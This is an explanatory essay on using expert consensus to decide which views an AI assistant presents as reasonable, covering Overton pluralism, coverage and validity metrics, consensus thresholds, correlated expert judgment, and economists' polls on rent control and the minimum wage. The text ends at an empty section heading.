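# Expert consensus as the line between reasonable and fringe views in AI answers

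## What it means to draw the line at expert consensus

The consensus criterion is a rule for deciding which views an AI assistant should present as reasonable when people disagree about a question of fact. A view counts as reasonable only if it fits what the relevant experts agree on or, where they disagree, if a real share of them hold it. The relevant experts are the people whose training and methods qualify them to judge the claim, and a consensus exists when the great majority of them accept it. Encyclopedias and broadcasters have long used similar rules. Developers of AI assistants need one because the assistant writes a new answer for every user, so someone has to decide in advance, at least roughly, what kinds of view belong in it.

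Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism. The assistant can say no and explain the evidence, or say no and add that some people believe otherwise, and why. It can also present a case for each side and leave the parent to choose, but that would be badly misleading, since large studies in several countries have looked for the link and not found it. Now suppose a city councillor asks whether the city should cap rents. Here a one-sided answer would be suspect, because although economists know a good deal about what rent caps do, whether to have one also depends on how much the councillor cares about sitting tenants, owners and people who have yet to move to the city. In both cases, the assistant has to choose which views to include even if it tries to stay neutral, because no answer is long enough to include them all.

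### Overton pluralism and the word "reasonable"

The most influential account of the problem in AI research is *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how AI systems might serve people with different values. One of its proposals is Overton pluralism, which aims for answers that present the whole range of reasonable responses to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

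They define a correct answer as one that someone can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer needs only suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Developers may impose additional restrictions, for example for safety. The Overton window for a question x is then the set W(x) of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that it gives every answer in the window and no others.

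The definition counts an answer as reasonable if it has some evidence behind it or if many people believe it. For many questions it makes no difference which test applies, since views with some evidence tend to have some following too, but it matters for the parent's question. If a fifth of a country's adults believe that vaccines cause autism, the belief can qualify through its popularity even though the evidence runs against it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window may lead models into false balance, presenting a settled claim and its fringe denial as comparably credible. They suggest that the model state the support or certainty for each answer alongside its content, but note that the language models of the time were poor at this.

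Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by polling a population, grouping the replies by meaning, and polling again on which groups are reasonable, perhaps with a minimum threshold of support. Another way is to list the unreasonable answers and use a second model to detect whether a response implies one of them. Sorensen and colleagues mention experts only among the limitations, where they write that expert annotators could decide what is reasonable but that this may be difficult to scale.

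The consensus criterion applies that passing suggestion to questions of fact. Scale is a difficulty, though probably a smaller one than it looks for well-studied questions, because surveys, reviews and official assessments already record what experts think and nobody has to convene a new panel for each query. For an obscure question, the model has to infer expert opinion from whatever the experts have written, which is much less reliable.

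### Coverage, validity and who writes the list

Whoever draws the window, a developer will want to measure whether a model's answers match it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works that runs to October 2026, give two ratios for this. Write M for the set of views in the model's answer and H for a reference list of views that people support or regard as defensible. Then

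Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Coverage is the share of views on the reference list that the answer includes, and validity is the share of views in the answer that are on the list. A developer needs both measures, because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views, including views that nobody holds. The comparison has to match views by meaning rather than wording, and count two paraphrases of one position as one view.

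A small invented case shows how much depends on H. Somebody asks what a rent cap does to the number of homes for rent, and the assistant's answer contains three views:

- A: the number falls.
- B: the number hardly changes, provided the cap exempts new buildings.
- C: the number rises, because owners stop holding flats empty in the hope of higher rents.

A panel of housing economists supplies a first reference list, which contains A and B. The answer includes both views (coverage 2/2, or 100%), but its third view, C, is fringe by this list (validity 2/3, or 67%). A poll of the city's residents supplies a second list, which contains A, B, C and a further view D, that the number never changes because owners have no other use for their buildings. All three views in the answer are reasonable by this list (validity 3/3, or 100%), but the answer omits D (coverage 3/4, or 75%). A developer who trained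 the model to match one list would push it away from the other.

Wu and Bodhwani note that the target depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible and how the judges' disagreements were handled. They also describe a version of Overton pluralism in which the reference list varies with the group that supplies it. The consensus criterion amounts to that version with the relevant expert community as the group. Researchers have not studied this version much. The survey found only four works on Overton pluralism that met its criteria for specifying whose views counted, and all four took a general population as the reference. Its other two classes of reference are countries or regions and social or demographic subgroups, so it has no separate class for people qualified to judge a claim.

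Where the list comes from matters more when a developer uses coverage to train a model, not only to grade it. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models this way, using a reward that rose with the fraction of reference views each answer matched. This worked as intended on their own test set, where one model with three billion parameters scored 46.7 on average after the training, compared with 27.2 when they only prompted it to give several perspectives.

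But the reference views began as machine-generated text about social situations, which people reviewed. Fu and colleagues then had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. That minimum may be harmless for a moral dilemma, but for the question about vaccines and autism it would force somebody to invent views. The reward also had no term for validity. It scored only coverage, distinctness and correct formatting, so the model was not penalized for adding a distinct view that matched no entry on the list.

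### The criterion as a threshold

Let s(y) be the share of relevant experts who hold view y on a factual question, and let t be a threshold between 0 and 1. Under this rule, the assistant treats y as reasonable if s(y) ≥ t. These views form the reference list, and the developer can compute coverage and validity against it.

In the strict version only the consensus gets in, which means setting t very high, say at 90%. The permissive version has a low t and admits any view that clears it. Take an invented survey of 200 toxicologists on whether a common food additive raises the risk of some disease, and compare the strict version with two permissive ones:

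| View | Share of experts | Strict (t = 90%) | Permissive (t = 5%) | Permissive (t = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect at ordinary doses | 91% | in | in | in |
| Higher risk, but only for people with a certain inherited condition | 6% | out | in | in |
| Higher risk for everyone | 3% | out | out | in |

The strict version gives a reader without training the view most likely to be right, and it keeps a small organised minority from pushing its view into the answer. But it leaves out the second view, which a reader with the inherited condition would surely want to hear about, and the twelve toxicologists who hold that view may well be the ones who have studied the condition. A 5% threshold would include it. Lowering the threshold to 2% would also show every reader the view of six toxicologists who think the additive harms everyone, and whether that helps or annoys readers depends a good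 deal on how the assistant words it.

A low threshold is therefore not enough on its own, because it determines which views an answer includes but not how much space each one gets. An answer that gave each of the three views a paragraph would hide the difference between 91% and 3%. Stating the shares, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, fixes much of this problem.

The strict version has a different problem when experts are divided. If housing economists split 60, 30, 7 and 3 percent over the four views about rent caps, no view reaches 90% and the strict list is empty. The assistant can then report only that the experts disagree, which is true but doesn't help the councillor much. That is why the criterion has two halves: it includes the consensus where one exists, and otherwise every view with a real share of support. But joining the halves creates an abrupt change at 90%. When 91% of toxicologists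 hold the first view, the view held by 6% is left out. If a new survey puts the first view at 89%, the permissive half applies and the 6% view is included, although its own support hasn't changed. A two-point shift seems too small to justify so large a change in the answer, and a developer would do better to let the attention a view gets vary smoothly with its support than to include or exclude it outright.

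The result also depends on how finely someone divides the views. At t = 5%, a position with 8% support is included. If someone splits it into two positions with 4% each, both are excluded, though no expert has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani notice the reverse effect in systems that give every listed perspective equal weight, where splitting a perspective in two increases its influence. Neither effect is a reason to abandon thresholds, but whoever picks t should also have to say who wrote the list of options.

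### How two developers treat expert support

Neither of the two best-known public documents on how an assistant should behave contains a threshold. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) describes how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave. On contested topics, OpenAI wants the assistant to stress the positions with the strongest scientific support and to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. This is closer to a sliding scale than to either version of the criterion. It avoids the jump at a threshold, but it doesn't specify how small a view's following can be before the assistant leaves it out.

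OpenAI also wants straightforward answers, without "false neutrality", where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. The assistant may explain that a theory has no factual evidence behind it, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user. The worked examples cover the two extremes. When asked whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, the assistant gives the benefits and the objections without taking a side, and when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it says yes. The difficult questions fall between these, and how the assistant should answer them depends on what counts as "valid", just as it depends on what counts as "reasonable" for Sorensen and colleagues.

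All this is a default. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can instruct the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user can ask for a one-sided argument that cities should ban buildings above three stories. The consensus criterion naturally has the same scope, since it concerns what an assistant presents as reasonable in its own answer and need not stop anyone from requesting a one-sided case for an unpopular view.

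OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the changes of August 18, 2026 clarified, among other things, how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which includes cases where a user takes a fringe claim for granted. A larger revision, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, followed on October 29, 2026 and reorganised the guidance around five values, one of them honesty and transparency. According to the company's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the update "adjusts some behavioral defaults". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". He complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers,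 so readers learn little from them about hard cases. The same complaint applies to the older example about tall people. Because OpenAI revises the document so often, anyone who wants to hold a model to its wording on scientific support should cite the dated version.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Claude's developer Anthropic published on January 21, 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask for calibration, meaning that Claude's confidence in a claim should match the evidence and sound reasoning behind it, even where that puts Claude in tension with official scientific or government bodies. This need not conflict with the consensus criterion, since a model that departs from a ministry's statement may be doing so because most of the relevant scientists do. The two approaches conflict only when the model's own reading of the evidence goes against the experts themselves. The model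 should then present the experts' view as the reasonable one if it follows the consensus criterion, or say what it finds more likely if it follows calibration alone. A well-calibrated model would, however, count the experts' agreement as a large part of the evidence.

This reflects a more general preference. Askell and colleagues mostly favour judgment over fixed rules because they think rules fail to anticipate every situation. They accept that rules make more sense where errors would do serious harm, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A worried parent's question about vaccines plausibly meets all of these conditions, while a question about an obscure point of housing economics may meet none. One could therefore hold a model to the strict criterion in some fields and leave it more room in others. Askell and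 colleagues also call their own document "a perpetual work in progress" and expect to revise it.

### The order of the work

Applying the criterion to a real question takes a series of decisions, and an early mistake undermines the later ones. The procedure assumes that expert agreement is evidence with a definite strength. The assistant first separates the factual claims in the question from the value judgments, since the criterion covers only the factual claims. For each claim, it then decides which experts count and measures how far they agree. Experts in a field may agree on its core findings but disagree on newer or more peripheral questions, so the assistant has to know which kind of claim it is assessing. It also matters whether the doubt or agreement is genuine or was produced by a party that gains from it.

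Expert organisations sometimes contradict one another, as medical societies do over certain treatments, and the assistant then has to report the split without pretending to resolve it. The next decisions are how to word the answer and how much space to give a minority view. Broadcasters faced the question of space long before AI developers did. Experts have sometimes agreed on something false, so the answer should allow for a reversal, to a degree that depends on how often reversals happen. The developer also has to test whether the model follows the rule. All of these steps are especially difficult when the subject is the risks of AI itself, because the relevant experts disagree about who counts as one and many of them work for the companies whose products they would be judging.

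## Why agreement among experts counts as evidence, and how much

If a toxicologist says a food additive is harmless, a reader has some reason to believe it. Agreement from ninety more may strengthen that reason a lot or add nothing, depending on how often each of them is right and how they came to agree.

### The argument from numbers

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument in 1785. He considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and a group that decides by majority vote. He assumed that every member is right with the same probability p, that p is above 1/2, and that one member's errors tell you nothing about another's. Under these assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. For an odd number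 n of members, it is

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. If each expert is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. So a large group of fairly poor judges can be very reliable.

If a hundred independent experts each had a 60% chance of being right, they would nearly always split roughly 60 to 40. The chance that 90 or more of them would choose the right answer is below one in a billion. Real experts agree that widely on many questions, including whether vaccines cause autism. When they do, either they are far more than 60% accurate on that question or something other than independent judgment led them to agree. The strength of their agreement as evidence depends on which explanation is correct.

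### How much correlation takes away

Experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry stresses that people who share evidence, concepts or methods tend to be right or wrong together, even if they vote in secret.

Suppose the published evidence is misleading on one question in five. Each expert is right 20% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest, so the average is still 60%. A majority of 11 experts is now right 74% of the time, almost as often as before. But a majority of 101 is right only 80% of the time, down from 98%, and adding a million more experts would not help, because a large majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

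Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of experts, the number of independent judgments that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Let n experts each estimate some quantity, with errors that have variance v and a correlation r between any two experts. The variance of their average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of m independent experts would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

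effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this formula for dependent forecasters in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. A hundred experts with a correlation r of 0.1 count as about nine independent ones. The effective number stays below 1/r however many experts there are.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
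| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The formula describes the precision of an average, so its result can't simply be used as the number of experts in Condorcet's theorem. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with a group whose members all copy one common vote some of the time and otherwise judge independently. If 101 experts of 60% accuracy copied the common vote a sixth of the time, their correlation would be 1/6 and their effective number slightly under six. Five independent experts reach the right majority 68% of the time, and seven reach it 71% of the time, but this group would reach it about 92% of the time. The experts with the misleading evidence have the same correlation but reached it only 80% of the time. So the pattern of dependence matters as well as its size, and errors from shared bad evidence are among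 the most damaging. A bias that every expert has is worse still because, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes, averaging doesn't reduce it.

In practice, r is hard to estimate. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine managers and sales staff who forecast the magazine's advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in a medical study, and as much as 0.97 in sports forecasting. With r = 0.6, the 13 forecasters would count as fewer than two independent ones. However, these are correlations between opinions, and the formula requires correlations between errors. Two perfect forecasters would always agree but share no errors. Measuring shared error requires the right answers, which nobody has for a question still in dispute, so the formula is more useful for showing why we shouldn't simply count experts than for scoring a particular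 consensus.

There is also some direct evidence that agreement can be uninformative. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared expert panels' forecasts with what later happened and found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. I would not apply this to the question of whether vaccines cause autism, where many separate studies bear on the answer, but it does count against treating a panel's agreement on an uncertain number as a sign of accuracy.

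### What makes experts agree

Most experts in a field have read the same papers, learned the same methods and heard each other's arguments. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the most important cause of agreement is overlap in the information itself, because experts who weigh highly correlated pieces of evidence quite differently will still reach similar conclusions. If ten toxicologists all rely on the same three studies of one strain of rat, their agreement is little more evidence than the opinion of one of them.

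Money and careers can have the same effect. A young researcher who needs a reference from a senior colleague has a reason not to contradict that colleague in print, and a shared funder can push a whole group in one direction. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that researchers competing with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. Laypeople have difficulty detecting this bias because the other experts they would normally ask share it.

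Discussion is more complicated because it makes experts more alike but also lets them correct one another. Suppose the 11 experts from Condorcet's example argue for a week and reach a shared view, and that views reached this way are right 85% of the time. Their effective number has fallen to one, but they are right more often than when they voted independently, which was 75% of the time. A reader therefore needs to know whether a second expert would have caught the first one's mistake.

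### What a second expert adds

Goldman mainly asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently has some expertise, and it is reasonable to put some trust in the people they train. But Goldman admits that a layperson can only occasionally find the track records of the experts in a given dispute.

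On agreement, his best-known example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. He makes the point precisely with Bayes' rule. Let X be an expert who believes a claim H, and Y a second expert who agrees. Y's agreement raises the odds of H by the factor

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

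For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1. The factor is also 1 for anyone who is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, even if that likelihood is only 40%. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that X accepts H 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If X accepts H, a reader who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, and a follower's agreement leaves the odds there. Now suppose Y checks X's work for errors and agrees 90% of the time if H is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Y's agreement triples the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. It counts as evidence, even though Y started from X's work and is far from independent, because Y is able to dissent when X is wrong.

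The larger camp is therefore not necessarily the more credible one. Goldman says he would not tell a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, given what is known about how each group forms its beliefs.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. I think it misleads in at least one kind of case. If a hundred trained people were free to follow anyone and chose to follow X, their agreement is evidence of X's reliability, although it adds nothing for a reader who already knows X's record.

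*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes a more pessimistic view, roughly that laypeople judge experts about as badly as they judge the subject itself. That may well be true of a person with ten minutes and a search engine, but the problem is less severe for a developer, who can spend months examining how a field reaches its conclusions.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

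In the 2013 philosophy paper *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller objects that Goldman's emphasis on experts reaching a belief by separate routes undervalues deliberation and the division of labour, which make experts depend on each other but often improve the result. Miller proposes asking what best explains the agreement. The experts may know the answer, but they may also have been lucky, share a prejudice, or have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller cites a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation, in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe exposure because they worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

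Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, each of them a matter of degree.

- *Social calibration.* The experts use the same evidential standards, formalism and basic picture of what they are studying, so that they really agree on the same thing. Miller's counterexample is the 1994 Cairo conference on population, where delegates signed a common text but could read terms like "reproductive rights" in different ways.
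- *Apparent consilience of evidence.* Several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to point elsewhere.
- *Social diversity.* The people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study, and then the discovery that tobacco companies had funded them all. Knowledge would no longer be the best explanation.

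The second condition seems to me the most useful for an AI developer, because it is relatively easy to look up. If animal experiments, population studies and chemistry all indicate that the additive is safe, the agreement of 91% of toxicologists deserves much more weight than if they had all relied on one trial. Diversity is harder to apply, because there is no obvious point at which a group becomes diverse enough, and a critic can always name some characteristic its members share. Miller accepts that this makes some past consensuses less secure than people thought.

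The historian of science Naomi Oreskes reaches a similar position from the history of research in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, part of a 2019 book. She thinks science earns trust because scientists engage with the world over long periods and because their institutions expose each claim to criticism. Just as we hire a plumber for her training and license and check her references, Oreskes thinks we should look at a scientist's record and be more careful when an interested party is paying. Peer review, conference discussion and tenure decisions serve to stop one person's preferences from controlling the result. As she told Radsken in *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she argues for trusting science as a process rather than scientists as people, and consensus is only one of five elements she looks for, along with diversity, method, evidence and values.

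This is a good answer to someone who asks why anyone should trust fallible people. It helps less with a particular claim, because the successes of science as a whole don't show that the process worked in a small subfield with four laboratories. To judge whether it did, one has to return to something like Miller's conditions.

### Two reasons to use consensus in AI answers

So far this section has considered accuracy as a reason a developer might adopt the consensus criterion, since what experts agree on tends to be true. A developer might also adopt it for neutrality, because deferring to experts spares the company from imposing its own opinion on a very large number of users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expresses a related worry that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality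 at a very broad level".

Neutrality is the weaker reason for relying on expert consensus, because somebody has to decide which experts count and how much agreement is enough. For example, a question about rent caps could be left to economists alone or also put to sociologists who study housing. Goldman's example of creationists shows that counting everyone who claims to be an expert doesn't settle this, because excluding creationists requires a judgment about their methods. A developer who picks the experts therefore influences the AI's answer, perhaps decisively.

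Neutrality is also no reason to prefer experts to anyone else, since a developer could avoid imposing its own opinion by polling the public or letting users vote. Toxicologists are worth asking about an additive because they are more likely to be right.

The neutrality argument still has some force. A company that publishes its rule for choosing experts commits itself before it knows what they will say about each question, and outsiders can object to the rule or catch the company breaking it. This constrains the company even though the rule reflects its own judgment. But where neutrality and accuracy conflict, I think accuracy should win. If a profession turned out to have hidden its disagreements, as the geneticists did, the developer could not adequately defend the assistant's answer by saying that it had left out its own opinion.

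### Should a capable model weigh the evidence itself?

A capable model might be more accurate if it judged the evidence itself instead of deferring to experts. Expert opinion summarizes the evidence, and a model that has read every study on the additive, including those most toxicologists never read, may not need the summary. If so, a model that deferred would discard information and repeat expert errors it could have caught. Askell and colleagues lean this way in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, where they say they want Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

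The usual reply is that users can't check how the model weighed the evidence. To them, the model is one more expert who contradicts the others, so they again face Goldman's problem of how a layperson can decide which expert to trust. A model may have an excellent record on questions with known answers, but that is only limited evidence of good judgment on a disputed one. A claim about what experts think is easier to test, because a journalist or a rival company can look up the survey or the official assessment.

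Asking several AI models is a weak check because they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test in which nine AI judges labelled 1,000 items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a simulated case with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, they are unanimously wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 in the statistical model that generates their answers, this happens about once in 66 questions, and a user who saw all 14 agree could not tell whether they were wrong.

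Such errors are more serious in a widely used model, which can give the same misreading of the literature to everyone who asks, than in a doctor, who misleads only some patients. Askell and colleagues themselves worry about this outsized influence and about people's views becoming more alike.

I find the reply convincing for most contested questions, but not all. Where a user can check the answer directly, as with a computer-checked proof, the model has little reason to wait for experts to agree. On other questions, a model can use its reading without users having to trust it blindly. For example, it can report that most toxicologists consider the additive safe, and add that 30 of the 40 papers they cite draw on the same data set, which a sceptical reader can check by looking up the papers.

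## Separating factual claims from value judgments in policy questions

When a city councillor asks whether to cap rents, a survey of economists can establish only what a cap would probably do. So the first step is to separate the claims that experts can settle from the value judgments.

| Part of the question | Kind | Have economists voted on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cap hold down rents for the tenants it covers? | Fact | Not directly |
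| Does it reduce the number of homes for rent? | Fact | Yes |
| Does it make those homes worse? | Fact | Only bundled with quantity |
| Does it make affordable homes easier to find? | Fact | Yes |
| Do tenants stay longer, and do neighbourhoods change more slowly? | Fact | No |
| How much should a sitting tenant's security count against a newcomer's chance of a home? | Value | No |

### What the Chicago economists voted on

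The votes come from a panel of about 40 prominent US economists run by the Clark Center (formerly the IGM Forum) at the University of Chicago's business school. Members say how far they agree with a statement and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. In 2012 the statement was that local limits on rent increases, such as those in New York and San Francisco, had a positive impact over the previous three decades on "the amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing" there.

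Sources report different results for the same poll of economists on rent control. Phelan's *81% of economists agree that rent controls are bad policy* reports that 81% disagreed with the poll's statement, and Fortune (2025) reports that 2% agreed, which is one member out of 41. PolicyEd's *No Vacancy* reports that 95% disagreed and 1% agreed. The 95% figure is probably weighted by confidence, while the 81% figure seems to count every member equally, including three who didn't answer. With a 90% threshold, the poll shows a consensus if we use the 95% figure but not if we use the 81% figure.

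The weighted share of a view is the total confidence of the members who hold it, divided by the total confidence of everyone who answered. The effect is easiest to see in a later poll, Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, which lists every vote on a four-year freeze of the city's stabilized rents:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing | 3 | 6 | 32 |
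| A freeze would substantially deter private housing investment | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Looser building rules, with no freeze, would substantially boost that investment | 39 | 1 | 1 |

On the first statement, 78% disagreed. Weighting answers by confidence raises this to 87%, mostly because the six uncertain members had little confidence and so count for almost nothing. Giving them so little weight makes sense if they hadn't studied the subject, but less sense if they had and found the evidence unclear. Confidence also depends partly on temperament or training. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) found that panel members with Chicago doctorates rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than those with Berkeley doctorates.

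The word "substantially" needs care too. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines a substantial effect as one large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved", so an economist can reject a claim of substantial benefit while still expecting a small one. The Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* reports that 74% of the panel (weighted) rejected the claim that President Biden's proposed 5% cap on rent increases by large landlords would make middle-income Americans substantially better off. Daron Acemoglu of MIT commented that he expected a positive effect on them but was unsure it would be substantial. An assistant that reported "74% of economists think the cap would hurt the middle class" would be making up a finding. The evidence on supply was more direct, since 72% agreed that the cap would substantially reduce the number of apartments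 for rent.

### How a finding becomes a verdict

None of these statements was about whether rent caps are good policy. Yet Fortune introduced the 2012 result by claiming that economists "universally, hate rent control", and Phelan's title presents it as a judgment on the policy. In *Rent Control*, an American Enterprise Institute paper, Pinto and Peter (2026) use the result to argue against rent control as a whole. Even the Clark Center's write-up of the Biden poll calls the cap a "counterproductive policy proposal".

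In Progressive International's *Economists unite in support of Zohran Mamdani’s plan for New York City* (2025), a group of economists endorsed a mayoral platform that included a rent freeze. An economist could sign that letter and still expect a freeze to deter investment, if they gave more weight to current renters.

The economist Peter Dorman complained that the 2012 question omitted the best argument for rent control, which is that stable residence makes for better neighbourhoods. *Pity the Landlord* (2012), a collection of blog posts that quotes him, adds that long-time tenants have an interest in staying where they are. It also objects on factual grounds that New York's rules did not apply to anything built since 1974, so they could hardly discourage builders. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley in effect replied to this in the New York poll, writing that investors will fear an expansion of the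 controls. How much an exemption helps therefore depends partly on whether investors expect it to last.

Who benefits from rent control is also a factual question, and people often get it wrong by generalising. Pinto and Peter write that higher-income households are overrepresented in rent-controlled units. But *Pity the Landlord* reproduces New York figures in which 6.7% of households in regulated apartments earned over $100,000, compared with 12.1% in market-rate ones.

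San Francisco extended rent control to more buildings in 1994. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, found that the affected landlords cut their supply of rental housing by 15%, which raised rents across the city by 5.1%. Tenants under the new controls gained a great deal. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, the higher rents cost $2.9 billion, with 42% of that falling on future residents. People who lived in the city at the time seem to have gained overall, at the expense of those who came later. Two councillors could accept all these figures and still vote differently because they disagree about how to weigh the interests of current and future residents.

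Most other studies find that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Konstantin Kholodilin, an economist at DIW Berlin, reviewed the literature, and the IEA, a free-market think tank, summarized his review in *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*. Of the 16 studies of rental supply counted in the summary, twelve found a fall, three found no effect and one found a rise. The evidence from Catalonia is less consistent. *Effectiveness of Rent Controls* (2026) links the region's 2024 cap to slower rent growth and fewer new tenancies, but reports that two studies of an earlier cap there disagreed about supply.

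### An answer for the councillor

A good answer to "Should my city cap rents?" might run as follows.

> A rent cap would probably help people who already rent and make it harder for others to find a home. Most economists expect caps to reduce the number of homes for rent, and 12 of 16 studies in one review found that they did. In San Francisco, affected landlords cut supply by 15% and rents across the city rose by about 5%, though tenants under the controls gained a lot. The size of the effect depends on the design, especially on whether new buildings are exempt and investors trust the exemption to last. It is up to you and your voters whether that trade-off is worth making. A cap can keep present tenants in their homes, if that matters most to you. If newcomers matter as much, a cap is a poor tool by itself, and looser building rules would do more for them. Public insurance against steep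 rent increases would also protect tenants and reduce supply less, but taxpayers would bear a cost.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for a scientist. A pure scientist offers findings without regard to their use, and a science arbiter answers the factual questions that a decision-maker asks. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to one option, while an honest broker lays out the options and what each would do. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to advocacy presented as science, which is roughly what happens when a vote about housing supply is treated as a verdict on rent control.

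The assistant acts as an arbiter in the first paragraph of the answer and as a broker in the second. Brokering is harder than it looks, because whoever writes the list of options also influences the choice. Pielke thought a varied committee would usually do it better than one person. An assistant has no committee, but it can at least include options that appeal to people with different priorities.

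### When experts disagree, and when they recommend

On the minimum wage, economists disagree about the facts as well. In 2013 the Clark Center asked its panel whether a federal minimum of $9 an hour would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Michael Greenstone thought the evidence showed fairly decisively that employment would not fall. Joseph Altonji expected a small fall, and Caroline Hoxby thought wages for such workers were already too high for the market to clear. Two members who expected some effect hesitated over the word "noticeably".

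A second question asked whether the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits, to make the increase "a desirable policy". Austan Goolsbee replied that this depended on one's social welfare function, the economist's term for how much each person's gains and losses count. Each vote on this question combines a forecast with a value judgment, and nobody can separate the two using the vote total alone. An assistant should report the range of findings on jobs and let the user weigh lost jobs against higher pay.

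Public health advice often already includes a judgment about how to weigh competing harms. In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US society of children's doctors, urged schools to plan with the goal of having pupils physically present. It had weighed the risk of infection against lost learning, missed meals, isolation and undetected abuse. In February 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tied opening to local infection rates and advised most middle and high schools to teach remotely where rates were high. Both bodies drew on real expertise, but their recommendations also depended on value judgments, so neither was a purely factual finding.

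To answer a parent or a school board, an assistant would have to separate the factual claims in expert advice on school closures from the value judgments. Epidemiologists can estimate how much closing schools slows the spread of a virus, and education researchers can estimate the lost learning. Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen found in 2021 that Dutch primary pupils lost about a fifth of a school year's progress during eight weeks of closure, with larger losses in less educated homes. Neither field can determine how many infections closure would have to prevent to justify that loss. The experts' recommendation is still worth reporting, provided the assistant adds what they were trading off.

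### Deciding how much evidence is enough

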